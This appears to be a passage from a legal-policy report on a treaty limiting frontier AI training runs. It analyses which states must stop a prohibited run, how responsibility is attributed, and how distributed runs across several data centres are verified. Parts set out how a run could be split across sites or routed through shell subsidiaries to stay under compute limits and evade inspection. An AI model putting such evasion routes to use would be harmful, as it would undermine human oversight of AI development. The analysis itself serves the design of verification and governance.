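Suppose the example company's laboratory in State B, a subsidiary registered there, trains a forbidden model on the company's chips in State C. Researchers from State D work in the laboratory. The parent in State A neither ordered the run nor helped with it. All four states have joined the treaty and made the same promise. The table shows, for each formula, which states would have a duty to stop the run if the treaty used it.

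| Formula | A (parent) | B (laboratory) | C (chips) | D (researchers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPT, Article II | No | No | No | No |
| BWC, Article IV | Arguable | Yes | Yes | Arguable |
| CWC, Article VII | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, over its citizens |
| Landmine treaty, Article 9 | Arguable | Yes | Yes | Arguable |
| AI draft, Articles I and IV | Depends on "entity" | Yes | Yes | Probably not |

B and C have a duty under every formula except the NPT's, because people start the run in B and the chips carry it out in C. The formulas differ on A and D, which matters most if B and C have not joined the treaty. Under the CWC's wording, A would then have no duty to act against its own company, and D could prosecute the researchers only when they came home.

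### A clause that closes the gaps

The following clause would give all four states a duty. It combines the corporate tests that are hardest to escape at the same time and adds the Chemical Weapons Convention's ban on assistance.

1. Each Party shall prohibit and prevent any training run above the limit, and the knowing supply of chips, money, staff or model weights for one:
   - (a) by anyone, in any place under its jurisdiction or control;
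   - (b) by its nationals, anywhere;
   - (c) by any company that is registered under its law, has its seat of management or its ultimate parent's headquarters on its territory, or is under the corporate control of such a company, anywhere.
2. The duty of each Party is separate, and another Party's failure to act does not excuse it.
3. No Party shall forbid or punish obedience to an order that another Party gives under this article.

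State A would have a duty under (c), B under (a) and (c), C under (a) and D under (b). Labco, the invented company registered in the Cayman Islands, managed in Singapore and ultimately owned from Beijing, would answer to Singapore and China. It would also answer to Britain, because its majority owner is a British company and Britain is responsible for the Cayman Islands' treaties.

A "jurisdiction or control" clause would require several governments to monitor the same training run, and each might wait for the others to act. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) offers a partial remedy. If one member has abandoned chemical weapons on another's territory, both have a full duty to destroy them, but the one that abandoned them must pay and provide the experts. An AI agreement could similarly require the state with the chips to act first, since it can usually stop the run fastest, and the parent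 company's home state to pay for inspections. Small states that register many companies but host none of their work would still have to find out what those companies do abroad.

Conflicting orders are a bigger problem. If the United States were a restrained state and Britain a permitted one, paragraph 1 would oblige the United States to order DeepMind's London laboratory to stop frontier work. Paragraph 3 would prevent British ministers from using the Protection of Trading Interests Act to resist the order. Britain would probably refuse to accept this without compensation. The drafters could instead exempt work in a permitted state, but then Alphabet could move all its frontier work to London.

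The clause would also revive the objection to extraterritorial law that the European Community raised in 1982. The objection is weaker here because states that sign consent to orders from the other members, but states that have not signed have given no such consent. If B stayed out, A could act only against the parent. If the parent sold the laboratory to a buyer in B, A's duty would end unless the agreement fixed the company's nationality as of an earlier date.

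Some governments might reject the whole agreement because of the corporate rule in paragraph 1(c). The CWC's negotiators left companies abroad out of Article VII, and 193 states have since joined the convention. Frontier AI involves far fewer companies than chemistry does, so an AI agreement would not need every member to accept the corporate rule. It could put 1(c) in a separate protocol for the few states where frontier companies have their headquarters, and ask everyone else to accept only the duties covering places and nationals. The protocol would achieve little unless the United States and China joined it.

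## Ventures for which several states answer: uranium enrichment, space launches and seabed mining

Under a "jurisdiction or control" clause, each state polices its own part of a multinational company. In uranium enrichment, spaceflight and deep-sea mining, governments have gone further and agreed how to share responsibility for a single venture. An AI agreement could borrow from all of these regimes, though none fits a company like Alphabet well.

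### Urenco's joint committee

Urenco, the company whose centrifuge designs A. Q. Khan copied, grew out of a treaty that Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands signed at the Dutch town of Almelo in March 1970. Each had been developing centrifuges in the 1960s, and they agreed to combine their work. Britain had nuclear weapons, which the NPT permitted, while the other two had signed the NPT as states that would not acquire them.

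The English text of the Treaty of Almelo is in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge Process* (1971). It created a Joint Committee with one representative from each government, which decides everything unanimously and can give Urenco binding orders. Urenco needs the committee's approval to:

- send centrifuge technology, or license its use, outside the three countries;
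- export equipment or enriched uranium outside them;
- choose the site of a major plant;
- change the make-up of the company.

Each government can therefore veto a foreign customer. Urenco must do its best to fill orders from customers in the three countries, and must fill them if the customer's government provides any extra finance needed.

The three governments also promised not to compete with Urenco. None may exploit centrifuges commercially on its own, and a government that plans new commercial research on centrifuges must first offer the project to Urenco, which has four months to accept.

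The treaty did not require Britain to give up its nuclear weapons, but it bars Urenco from making weapons-grade uranium for bombs, even in Britain. Euratom, the European nuclear agency, inspects the plants in its member states, and the IAEA has a role under its own agreements with the three governments.

Private investors have accepted these rules. The British and Dutch governments each own a third of Urenco, and the German energy companies E.ON and RWE share the remaining third, according to Urenco's *GRI Index 2025*. The treaty did not stop Khan from leaving with the designs about four years after it took effect, but none of the three governments has withdrawn from it.

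### Urenco in America and France

Urenco's technology can go to another country only with the three governments' agreement. When Urenco wanted to build a plant in the United States, the governments needed an agreement with Washington even to send the classified information for the licence application (Foreign and Commonwealth Office, 1990). Another agreement in 1992 allowed the plant to be built at Eunice in New Mexico. It is now almost as large as Urenco's plant at Almelo, and Urenco is expanding both, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *URENCO enrichment capacity expansion plans* (2026).

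The 1992 agreement allows the Eunice plant and the uranium it enriches to be used only for "peaceful, non-explosive purposes", although the United States has nuclear weapons. This raised the question of whether the uranium could fuel reactors that make tritium, a form of hydrogen that makes warheads more powerful. The US government makes tritium in power reactors owned by the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal utility, and Urenco had a contract to enrich uranium for the utility.

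Garvey (2012), in *Peaceful Use Restrictions on Uranium Enriched at the Urenco Uranium Enrichment Facility*, a memo for a member of Congress, found two plausible readings of the peaceful use restriction. The restriction covers Urenco's uranium and any "special nuclear material", such as plutonium, that a reactor makes from it. Tritium is not in that category, so on a narrow reading reactors could use the uranium to make tritium. On a broad reading they could not, because the uranium would still have helped to make a weapon. The Department of Energy has avoided the problem by insisting on American uranium enriched with American technology.

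An AI agreement would raise the same question about what people make with a restricted model. It could extend the restriction to copies of the weights and to models trained on the restricted model's answers. But if a restricted model only wrote the training code for its successor, the successor would be like the tritium, and the parties would need to decide beforehand whether the restriction covered it.

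France joined the arrangement in 2005. The French company Areva wanted centrifuges to replace an old enrichment plant and took a half share in Enrichment Technology Company (ETC), which develops and makes them for Urenco. The two owners, Areva and Urenco, still compete to sell enrichment. The resulting Treaty of Cardiff, published in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Agreement regarding Collaboration in Centrifuge Technology* (2007), set up a similar committee of four governments.

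Under the Cardiff treaty, people need clearance from a national agency, and a reason to know, before they can see information about the technology graded confidential or above. Citizens of any country other than the four may not see it unless the committee agrees, and owning shares in ETC gives nobody access. If information leaks, the state where the leak happened investigates and decides whether to prosecute. France also put any plant on its territory that uses ETC's technology under IAEA safeguards, which the NPT does not require of a nuclear-armed state.

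A later treaty, the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Agreement regarding the Establishment, Construction and Operation of Uranium Enrichment Installations* (2012), sets similar conditions for any further plants in the United States. It forbids the US government to pass the technology on to countries outside the agreement.

### A joint committee for an AI company

States A, B and C could sign a treaty of this kind covering the example company, which has its parent in A, its laboratory in B and its data centre in C. The company would need their committee's approval to train a model above a set size, move weights to another country or change owners.

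If B is restrained and A is permitted, B could keep the laboratory open and veto only frontier training runs. If the treaty copied Urenco's rule on orders, B's hospitals and businesses would also have a right to use the company's models, which would protect them from a sudden cut-off like the American one in June 2026.

State A would gain much less, because B's veto would also cover the company's work in A. A government that wanted to stay at the frontier would be unlikely to accept that. A could propose that the committee supervise only a joint subsidiary, made up of the laboratory and the data centre, while the parent continued frontier work at home. Britain's weapons programme and Urenco coexist in this way. But a bomb factory and an enrichment plant are on separate sites, while an AI company's researchers share code and ideas every day. The arrangement would require keeping the subsidiary's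 staff out of the parent's systems, which would make the subsidiary much less useful.

If the treaty copied the Cardiff rule, the researchers from State D would need the committee's unanimous consent to keep their jobs. State D could avoid this by joining the treaty.

### Launching states

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes governments responsible for what their companies do in space. Article VI requires the "appropriate" state to authorise and continually supervise a private company, but does not specify which state that is. Article VIII gives jurisdiction and control over a satellite to the state that registers it.

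The Liability Convention of 1972 defines a launching state as one that launches an object, procures the launch, or provides the territory or facility for it. Several states can therefore be launching states for the same launch. If the object causes damage on the ground or to an aircraft in flight, they are all liable, even if nobody was at fault. The injured state can claim the full amount from any of them, and the one that pays can recover a share from the others.

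Rocket Lab is based in California but launches most of its rockets from the Mahia Peninsula in New Zealand. In December 2020 it put a radar satellite into orbit from there for Synspective, a Tokyo company.

| Ground in the definition | State | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Launches | United States, and arguably New Zealand | The parent is American, but its New Zealand subsidiary helps carry out launches |
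| Procures the launch | Japan, arguably | A Japanese company paid for it |
| Territory or facility | New Zealand | The rocket took off from Mahia |

The entries for the United States and Japan are less certain because the convention refers to the actions of states, and here the actions were those of companies. Lawyers who think private launches count rely on Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty. New Zealand is a launching state under any reading of the convention. If the rocket had fallen on a village in Chile, Chile could have claimed full compensation from New Zealand. New Zealand's 2017 space law therefore allows the government to require launch companies to indemnify it.

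Governments have rarely used the convention. In 1978 a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor broke up over northern Canada. Canada claimed about six million Canadian dollars, and the Soviet Union paid three million in 1981 without admitting liability.

Liability is harder to establish for collisions in orbit, because a state is liable only if it or people it is responsible for were at fault. In 2009 a defunct Russian satellite hit a working one owned by the American company Iridium. Russia had launched both, and neither the Russian nor the American government made a claim.

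### Training states

An AI agreement could define a "training state" just as broadly. A state would qualify if a company registered or headquartered there carried out or paid for the training run, if people on its territory directed the run, or if chips on its territory performed it. Explicitly including companies in the definition would avoid the kind of doubt that exists about Japan and the United States in the Rocket Lab case.

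If the example company's laboratory in B trained a model on the chips in C, A, B and C would all be training states. D would not be, because the definition ignores the nationality of the staff. This omission is a weakness if B and C stay outside the agreement, since D might then be the only member connected to the people doing the work.

The definition would be most useful against a divided training run. Ten countries could each host a tenth of a run of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, five times the limit in MIRI's draft. Each country's chips would perform only 5 × 10²³ FLOP, half the limit, but all ten countries would be training states for the whole run, so none could use its small share as a defense.

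Two other features of space law would help. A state remains a launching state after the satellite is sold, so under the same rule A could not escape responsibility for a model by letting its company sell the weights. Launching states must also agree on which of them will register the satellite. If training states did the same for each model, other governments would know which state to ask about it, although registration would not give that state control over copies of the weights abroad.

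Liability would work less well. Investigators can usually tell whose satellite fell on a village, but if criminals used an AI model to attack a bank, the states involved would argue about how much the model had contributed. A prohibited training run might also do no damage before somebody discovered it. The agreement would need to require every training state to stop the run, with liability as an extra incentive. That incentive would be weakest for the most dangerous runs, because no state could pay for the worst outcomes that MIRI fears.

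### Sponsoring states

Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a company that wants to mine the seabed beyond national waters needs sponsorship from the state whose nationality it holds. If another member state or its nationals effectively control the company, that state must sponsor it too. The International Seabed Authority, which regulates this mining, then decides whether to give the company a contract.

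Nauru, a Pacific island state of about 12,000 people, wanted to sponsor a company but feared it could not afford the liability if something went wrong. The Authority put the question to the Seabed Disputes Chamber, part of the international tribunal for the law of the sea. The chamber answered in an advisory opinion in February 2011 that a sponsor must pass laws and take reasonable steps to make its company comply, and that a sponsor that has done so is not liable for the company's breach.

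The chamber refused to set generally lower standards for developing countries. It warned that companies would otherwise register in states with weak rules and compared the danger to shipping, where owners register vessels under flags "of convenience". Nauru went ahead, and its company, Nauru Ocean Resources Inc. (NORI), signed an exploration contract in July 2011 (International Seabed Authority, 2026).

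NORI is now a subsidiary of The Metals Company, which also owns a company that Tonga sponsors. Sources differ on the parent's nationality. Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026) calls it Canadian, while Oceanographic's *Deep sea mining* calls it American. The company is registered in Canada and lists its shares in New York. If effective control meant ownership, Canada would probably have had to sponsor NORI as well, but the Authority has usually accepted registration and regulation by the sponsor as enough.

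### The Metals Company's American application

In April 2025 Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to make deep-sea mining easier, including in international waters. The United States has never joined the Law of the Sea Convention, and a 1980 American law lets it license seabed mining itself. According to EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026), The Metals Company soon announced that its American subsidiary would seek permission to mine under American law instead of the Convention.

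RNZ (2025) reported that the company also planned to keep its international exploration contracts. Nauru did not object. It revised its agreement with the company in 2025, according to Scoop's *Nauru, Metals Company revise deep sea mining agreement*. Greenpeace International, which opposes the mining, points out that NORI will pay Nauru if the American subsidiary mines. Nauru can earn money from mining that it does not sponsor and has no duty to supervise.

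In July 2025 the Authority opened an inquiry into whether its contractors had broken its rules. NORI and its Tongan sister company challenged the inquiry before the Seabed Disputes Chamber, which issued interim orders on 18 July 2026. Nauru's government called the result a unanimous decision in NORI's favour, while Oceanographic reported that the contractor had lost. The orders did not settle the main dispute, and the Authority says its inquiry is continuing (Ocean Mining Intel's *ISA Responds to ITLOS Seabed Disputes Chamber Provisional Measures Orders*).

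Two days after the orders, the Authority's council extended NORI's contract for five years, according to PINA's *Naoero backs fair seabed governance as ISA extends NORI exploration contract* (2026). Naoero is Nauru's new official name. Some governments stressed that the renewal was "not a sign of approval". Members also discussed asking the chamber for an opinion on mining outside the convention, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026).

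In November the company said it expected an American decision on its exploration licence and mining permit by mid-December 2026. Conservation groups are suing over the US government's handling of the exploration application (Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026)).

### Sponsorship for training runs

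In the AI version, no company could start a training run above the limit without a sponsoring state, and restrained states would promise never to sponsor one. If the example company's laboratory were a subsidiary registered in B, both A and B would have to sponsor its runs, since the parent in A controls it, and either could block them by refusing. This rule handles conflicting promises better than a "jurisdiction or control" clause, because a permitted state would have accepted in advance that its permission alone was not enough.

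The company could respond by setting up a subsidiary in State E, a small permitted state with no researchers or data centre, and making it the official developer. A and E would then sponsor the run, and B would have no say even though researchers there did the work. If the regulator accepted registration as proof of control, as the Seabed Authority has tended to do, E could sponsor the run alone.

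The drafters could prevent this by also requiring sponsorship from every state where staff direct the run or chips perform it. B and C would then each have a veto. But they could not stop A from leaving the system and licensing the company on its own, as the United States is doing with seabed mining. An AI agreement might deter this better than the Seabed Authority has, because its members could refuse to sell chips to companies with such a licence. That would work only if the state that left did not control the supply of chips.

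### Companies that came before the rules

Governments wrote the rules for these industries early. They created Urenco from programmes they already ran or supported, and they carried out nearly all launches when they agreed on the main space treaties. Nobody has begun commercial mining of the deep seabed, and the Seabed Authority still has not finished the rules for it, as Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026) reported.

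Frontier AI companies already have laboratories, customers and shareholders in many countries, and did not need a state to sponsor them. A joint committee for Alphabet would give foreign governments vetoes over a business that its shareholders built without them. Alphabet would resist this, and the American government would have little reason to overrule the company. A new rule on training states or sponsors would meet less resistance because it would leave ownership unchanged, but it would still put conditions on work that companies now do freely.

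Governments have more influence when a company wants something new. Areva accepted the committee, the secrecy rules and the inspectors because it wanted Urenco's centrifuges, and Rocket Lab accepted New Zealand's space law although it had built its launch site before the law existed. An AI company that wants land and electricity for a large data centre might likewise accept a sponsorship rule in return.

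A joint committee would be easiest to set up for a company founded by governments, such as the partnership of mid-sized economies that Abecassis and colleagues propose. The governments could agree on a limit for training runs, access to the models and rules for foreign staff before the company hired anyone. This arrangement would not cover Google, OpenAI or their Chinese competitors.

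## Attributing a prohibited training run to a state

If the parties to an AI agreement did not settle in advance which states are responsible for a training run, they would have to determine this after a violation, under the general law of state responsibility. They would need to establish whether a prohibited run took place, whose conduct it was, and which state broke which duty.

Whether a prohibited run took place, who conducted it, and whether the state broke its obligations are separate questions. Inspectors might prove from chip and electricity records that somebody in State C had used five times MIRI's limit, without finding out who rented the chips. They might trace the run to the example company and still conclude that C had kept its promise, because it had promised only to take reasonable precautions. And if C had turned the inspectors away, it would have broken its duty to admit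 them even if nobody had trained anything.

Only states are parties to the agreement, so the company cannot break it. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes a similar point about human rights law, under which private developers currently have no duty to take precautions against AI that threatens human survival. The other parties can bring a complaint only against a state, so they need a legal link between that state and the training run.

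### When a company's conduct counts as the state's

The International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, completed in 2001, are in the Centre for International Law's *2001 Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001). The articles are not a treaty, but courts apply many of them as customary law. Under article 2, a state commits a wrongful act when its conduct, which can be a failure to act, breaches one of its international obligations. A state could therefore be responsible for a prohibited training run because the run counts as its own act, or because it failed to stop someone else's.

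Attribution is the legal step of treating conduct as the act of a particular state. The table lists the four rules most likely to matter for AI.

| Article | Whose conduct counts as the state's | Possible AI case |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | State organs, such as ministries, courts and armed forces | A defence ministry's laboratory trains a model above the limit |
| 5 | Private bodies with legal power to exercise public authority, when they use it | A cloud provider that licenses training runs for the government approves one above the limit |
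| 8 | People who act on the state's instructions, or under its direction or control | A company trains the model because a minister told it to |
| 11 | Anyone whose conduct the state acknowledges and adopts as its own | A government takes over a company's illegal run and finishes it |

A state also answers for officials who exceed their powers, so it could not avoid responsibility by blaming a laboratory director who ignored the ban. It cannot use its own law as an excuse either. If Britain signed an agreement and Parliament never passed the Act needed to close a laboratory, Britain would still be in breach.

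The rule on adopted conduct has a famous precedent in the case of the American embassy in Tehran, which militants seized in November 1979. Crawford explains in *The International Law Commission's Articles on State Responsibility*, which reprints the commission's official commentaries, that the ICJ held Iran was at first responsible only for failing to protect the embassy, but that the occupation became an act of the Iranian state once Ayatollah Khomeini had approved it and decided to continue it.

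A government's approval of a company's prohibited training run is normally not enough to make the run an act of the state. For example, a minister's praise for the model as a national achievement would not be enough. Seizing the weights and using the model in the army probably would be, but lawyers could argue that the government had adopted only the finished model and not the training. An agreement could settle this by providing that a government that keeps the weights also adopts the training run.

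State ownership of a company is also not enough to attribute its conduct to the state. Crawford notes that international law usually treats a state-owned company as separate from the state. A tribunal hearing American claims against Iran did not attribute a seizure of property by Iran's national oil company to the state, because nobody had proved that the state used its ownership to direct the seizure. The tribunal did attribute conduct to Iran where the state had used its control of a company to get a particular result.

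This would be hard to apply to G42, because Sheikh Tahnoun, who controls the company, is also the UAE's national security adviser. If G42 rented out chips for a prohibited run as ordinary business, the run would probably not be an act of the UAE. If Sheikh Tahnoun, acting as a government official, told G42 to do so, it would be. Only those present might know which role he was speaking in.

Article 16 makes a state responsible for knowingly helping another state commit a wrongful act, but only if the act would also be wrongful for the helper. That condition leaves a gap in any agreement that restrains some states and permits others. Suppose an agreement forbids Britain to train a certain kind of model but permits the United States to. If British government scientists trained one on chips that the United States lent them, knowing what they were for, Britain would be in breach. Article 16 would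 not make the United States responsible, because it was free to train such a model itself. The NPT deals with this by separately forbidding its nuclear-armed members to help others acquire nuclear weapons. An AI agreement would need a similar duty for permitted states.

### Effective control and overall control

Private companies carry out most frontier runs, so the dispute would usually be over article 8 and the meaning of "control". International courts have defined control in two ways, both in cases about armed groups.

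In the 1980s the United States financed, trained and equipped the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. Nicaragua argued that this made the United States responsible for everything the contras did. The ICJ disagreed in 1986. It held the United States responsible for its own support, but it would attribute the contras' abuses to the United States only with proof that it had "effective control" of the operations in which the abuses happened.

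In 1999 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia adopted a looser test in the case of Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb. It had to decide whether Yugoslavia's involvement had made the war in Bosnia international, and it held that "overall control" of an armed force was enough. The state had to help plan and supervise the force's military operations, not just pay for and equip it, but it did not have to direct each operation. Crawford points out that the tribunal was trying an individual for crimes, not deciding whether a state was responsible.

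The ICJ kept to its own test in the 2007 judgment on Bosnia's case against Serbia over the genocide at Srebrenica, where Bosnian Serb forces killed thousands of Muslim men and boys in July 1995. Belgrade had supported those forces and paid some of their officers' salaries. According to the court's summary, it required proof that the state had given instructions or exercised effective control in each operation in which the violations occurred. It found no such proof for the killings, so it did not attribute them to Serbia.

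A private training run would rarely be attributable to a state under the ICJ's test. A government may subsidise a company, approve its data centre and buy its models without deciding what it trains or when. The power to stop a company does not amount to directing it either. The US government got Anthropic to switch off two models within hours in June 2026, but it had not told Anthropic to train them.

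The looser test would not help much, because the Tadić tribunal confined it to groups organised like an army. For other private people, the tribunal still looked for specific instructions or later public approval by the state. Even if a court extended the test to companies, it would mainly cover projects in which officials helped plan and supervise the training. In Belfield's proposed joint project of the United States and its allies, officials might direct the runs closely enough to satisfy either test.

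Both tests favour a government that breaks its promise through a private company and leaves no written orders. The parties could prevent this by writing their own rule into the treaty, since article 55 of the commission's articles lets special rules override the general ones. The rule could, for example, treat any run by a company with a frontier licence as an act of the state that issued the licence. Governments would then be careful about issuing licences, but the general tests would still apply to a company that trained without one.

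### The duty to take care

When nobody can attribute the run to a state, the other parties can still ask whether the host state did enough to prevent it, as its duty of due diligence requires. The ICJ's first case, *Corfu Channel*, is still the best guide to what a host state must know before it is at fault.

In October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters off the island of Corfu, and more than forty sailors died. Britain could not prove who had laid the mines, but in 1949 the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible because it had watched the strait closely and nobody could have laid the mines without its knowledge. Experts sent to the site had found that lookouts on the coast would have noticed the minelaying. The court held that Albania had a duty to warn the ships and ordered it to pay Britain almost £844,000.

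The judges did not accept that Albania must have known about the mines simply because they were in its waters. But they recognised that a victim cannot collect evidence in another state's territory, and so allowed Britain to rely more freely on inference. The same reasoning would work against a state that hosted a one-gigawatt data centre and said it had never noticed. It would be much weaker if the prohibited run had used a thousand rented chips in a building with fifty thousand others.

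The ICJ described the duty in more detail in *Pulp Mills* (2010). Argentina had sued Uruguay, the host state, for letting the Finnish company Botnia build and run a mill on the river between the two countries. It did not sue Finland. The court held that a state must adopt suitable rules and enforce them vigilantly, including by monitoring private operators. It found that Uruguay had broken its duty to notify and consult Argentina, but that Argentina had not proved a lack of care in protecting the river.

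In the Srebrenica case, the ICJ also considered whether Serbia had met its duty to prevent genocide. The court called this a duty of conduct, not of result, so a state that uses every means reasonably available to it meets the duty even if it fails to prevent the genocide. Serbia had more influence over the Bosnian Serb forces than any other state and must have known of the serious risk, but it did nothing. It was therefore responsible for failing to try to prevent the genocide, even though the genocide itself was not attributable to it.

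Serbia's duty applied to events in another country because Serbia had influence there. Under an AI agreement based on the same reasoning, a parent company's home state would have to use its influence over a foreign subsidiary even if the subsidiary's conduct could not be attributed to that state. For example, the United States would have to act if it had good reason to expect a prohibited run by Google DeepMind in London.

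The International Court of Justice (ICJ) applied similar principles to climate change in an advisory opinion of July 2025. *The ICJ Advisory Opinion*, an analysis by the law firm Hausfeld, explains that private emissions are not acts of the state, but that a state may be responsible for failing to regulate them with due diligence. Each responsible state also answers separately, and cannot use the others' responsibility as an excuse. According to the American Society of International Law, the opinion ties the care that states owe under the Paris Agreement to their respective capabilities. A similar rule for AI would help a small host state.

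None of these cases concerned computing. Smoke and mines do damage directly, while a training run may harm nobody until someone uses the model. It is doubtful that general international law already obliges a state to stop one, so the duty would have to come from the AI agreement. Crawford stresses that whether a state is in breach depends on the precise terms of its obligation. For a training run, those terms include exactly what the limit covers.

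### One run in three countries

Suppose the limit is MIRI's 10²⁴ FLOP. The example company trains a model with 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, divided equally among its data centre in State C and two more in States F and G. Each site performs 4 × 10²³ FLOP, 40% of the limit. The laboratory in B directs the run, the parent in A pays for it, and local subsidiaries own the data centres. All five states have signed the agreement.

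| Rule | What inspectors add up | Over the limit? | States in breach if they must prevent every violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per site | Computation at one data centre: 4 × 10²³ | No | None |
| Per company | The whole group's computation: 1.2 × 10²⁴ | Yes | A, because its parent company heads the group |
| Per run | All computation for one model: 1.2 × 10²⁴ | Yes | A, B, C, F and G |

A per-site rule is the easiest to enforce because each government only has to inspect sites on its own territory, but it misses this run.

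The result of a per-company rule depends on what counts as a company. If each registered subsidiary counts separately, the three owners of the data centres are all below the limit. The laboratory in B might still exceed it, since it directed the whole run, and B would then be in breach instead of A. If three unrelated companies had each contributed a third of the work, perhaps none would have exceeded it.

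The per-run rule fits the purpose of the limit best, because the model is the same wherever the chips are. It is also the hardest on C, F and G, because it puts each in breach partly because of computation that party could not inspect. American export rules already count linked data centres together, but they do so to decide whether a supplier needs a licence, not whether a foreign government has broken a promise.

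If a treaty's rule applies to each site separately, general law would not extend it to the whole run. Article 15 covers a breach consisting of a series of actions by one state that are wrongful only when taken together, so it does not add F's conduct to C's. The treaty would have to define the run as a whole and specify who has a duty to prevent it.

If several states were responsible for the same wrongful act, article 47 would let the other parties pursue any of them, just as a state harmed by a jointly launched satellite can pursue any of the launching states. Here, each government might instead have breached its own separate duty, but the outcome would be much the same because each would be responsible for its own breach.

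#### What each government could have known

Suppose each site used 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips at half speed. The run would take a little over nine days, and the total would pass 10²⁴ FLOP about a day and a half before the end. Until then, nobody would have exceeded the limit under any of the three rules. Under article 14, a state breaks a duty to prevent an event only when the event happens, so for governments to act in time, the agreement would need a duty to report planned runs.

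C could have known how many chips were busy, for how long, and who the customer was. The chips would have drawn about 0.7 megawatts before cooling, an ordinary load for a data centre. F and G would have had the same information about their own sites. Each would have needed the records of the other two to discover the violation. B could have asked the laboratory for its plans and code, and A could have asked the parent for the budget, so either could have learned the total from a single company.

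Any one of the three hosts could have prevented the violation by stopping its share, since the other two shares total only 8 × 10²³ FLOP. This counts against a host that had been warned. In the Srebrenica case, the court went further and refused to excuse a state merely because its own efforts would not have been enough, since the combined efforts of several states might have been enough.

MIRI's draft would give the hosts much more information than a bare limit would. Each share is forty times the 10²² FLOP above which Scher and colleagues would require approval and monitoring, and each group of chips is far larger than the 16 H100s that may stay outside a monitored facility. The version on the website If Anyone Builds It requires a government to submit the training code and an estimate of the total computation before such a run starts. An honest report from any of the three hosts would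 have revealed the violation. A host that submitted no report would have broken its duty to submit one, however small its share.

That version also leaves unclear whether a state "permits" a run it doesn't know about. Members may not "permit" any entity within their jurisdiction to exceed the limit, and must report and halt a prohibited run that they discover. A host could argue that it had not permitted a run it never noticed, because permitting something usually implies knowing about it. The other parties could reply that a government permits whatever it makes no effort to find. The drafters should choose one meaning, since most disputes about hosts would depend on it.

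### Evidence of a run across distant sites

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that large training runs usually take place in one or a few data centres but do not have to, as Google showed by training early Gemini models across several sites. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, concludes that a run above a compute limit could be spread over many smaller sites, and recommends chip tracking, forensic accounting and whistle-blowing to detect such runs.

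Even proof that a run took place may not settle whether it was prohibited. In the example, the providers' records show 3,000 chips used for a little over nine days. The run took 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP if the chips averaged half of full speed, but 9.6 × 10²³, which is legal, if they averaged 40 percent. A customer accused of slightly exceeding the limit would claim the lower figure, and the accuser could not disprove it from billing records. The parties would need better measurements, or a rule that counted chips as if they had always run at a fixed speed.

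Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent ways of checking such claims, based on a literature review and 18 interviews with experts. Three are technical:

- security features inside the chips that record what they do;
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips;
- sensors that measure things such as electricity use.

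The others rely on people, through whistle-blower programmes, staff interviews and intelligence agencies. Baker and colleagues think that each method could eventually verify compliance alone, and that together the methods would compensate for one another's weaknesses. But they expect cheats to be able to evade the technical methods until research has advanced substantially. The methods that rely on people need less preparation, but their effectiveness is unclear.

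These methods were also designed for training runs that use thousands of chips over several months. A run that uses a thousand chips for nine days is far smaller, so a limit as low as MIRI's would need a much more intrusive system.

The table compares the main kinds of evidence by what they could establish in the three-country case.

| Evidence | Did a prohibited run happen? | Whose conduct was it? | Did the government know? |
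|---|---|---|---|
| Records kept by the chips | Yes, if all three sites have them | Only with the customer's identity attached | No |
| Providers' billing records | Roughly | The customer that paid, which may be a front | Only if the provider told officials |
| Inspections | Often, if inspectors come in time | Sometimes, from contracts and code | Sometimes, from licences and letters |
| Whistle-blowers and interviews | Yes, if they know the whole project | Usually | Only if they dealt with officials |
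| Intelligence | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes, and it may be the only direct evidence |

A technician in G who replaced failed chips might not know that the other two sites existed, while a researcher in B would know the whole plan. Whistle-blower programmes should therefore concentrate on laboratories, including those in states with no large data centres. Baker and colleagues warn that a programme's success depends on the number and loyalty of accomplices. A researcher who expects a government to punish informants will probably stay silent.

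Records from the chips would be the hardest evidence to dispute. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that data centres which routinely keep verifiable records could use them to settle claims about a specific incident, but notes that this would reveal nothing about data centres without the devices. If C and F had the devices and G did not, inspectors could prove only 8 × 10²³ FLOP of the run, which is below the limit.

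The parties would also have to agree on how much proof is enough. For genocide, the ICJ requires fully conclusive evidence, and under that standard few hidden training runs would lead to a finding. Intelligence is also hard to use as proof, because agencies dislike revealing their sources and other governments cannot check what they are told. In 2003, the United States presented confident intelligence about Iraq's weapons, and most of it was wrong.

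Baker and colleagues suggest a partial solution that nuclear inspectors already use. The parties can presume a violation when a state refuses to cooperate, and can make the refusal itself a violation. If G would not hand over its records, the other parties would not have to prove what its chips had computed. This resembles the inference against Albania in *Corfu Channel*, except that the parties would write the rule down beforehand.

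### Strict or fault-based responsibility for hosts

A treaty could make a host state strictly responsible for any prohibited run that used chips on its territory, however careful the state had been, or it could adopt fault-based responsibility, under which the state would be responsible only if it had failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the run. The commission's articles allow either rule because they leave the content of the duty to the treaty.

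Supporters of strict responsibility can point out that the other parties would never have to prove what officials knew. A host that expected to pay for its tenants' violations would also inspect them more often and ask them for guarantees, as New Zealand does with launch companies. The host chose to have the data centre and collects the taxes. It also could not plead an unforeseeable event, since article 23 denies that defence to a state that has assumed the risk.

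A small host state would object that it cannot see what its tenants compute. Its regulator might have a few staff, none of whom has ever seen a large training run. In the three-country example, G would be held responsible for 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP after seeing a third of it. G might reasonably stay out of the agreement because of that risk, and companies with something to hide would move their chips there.

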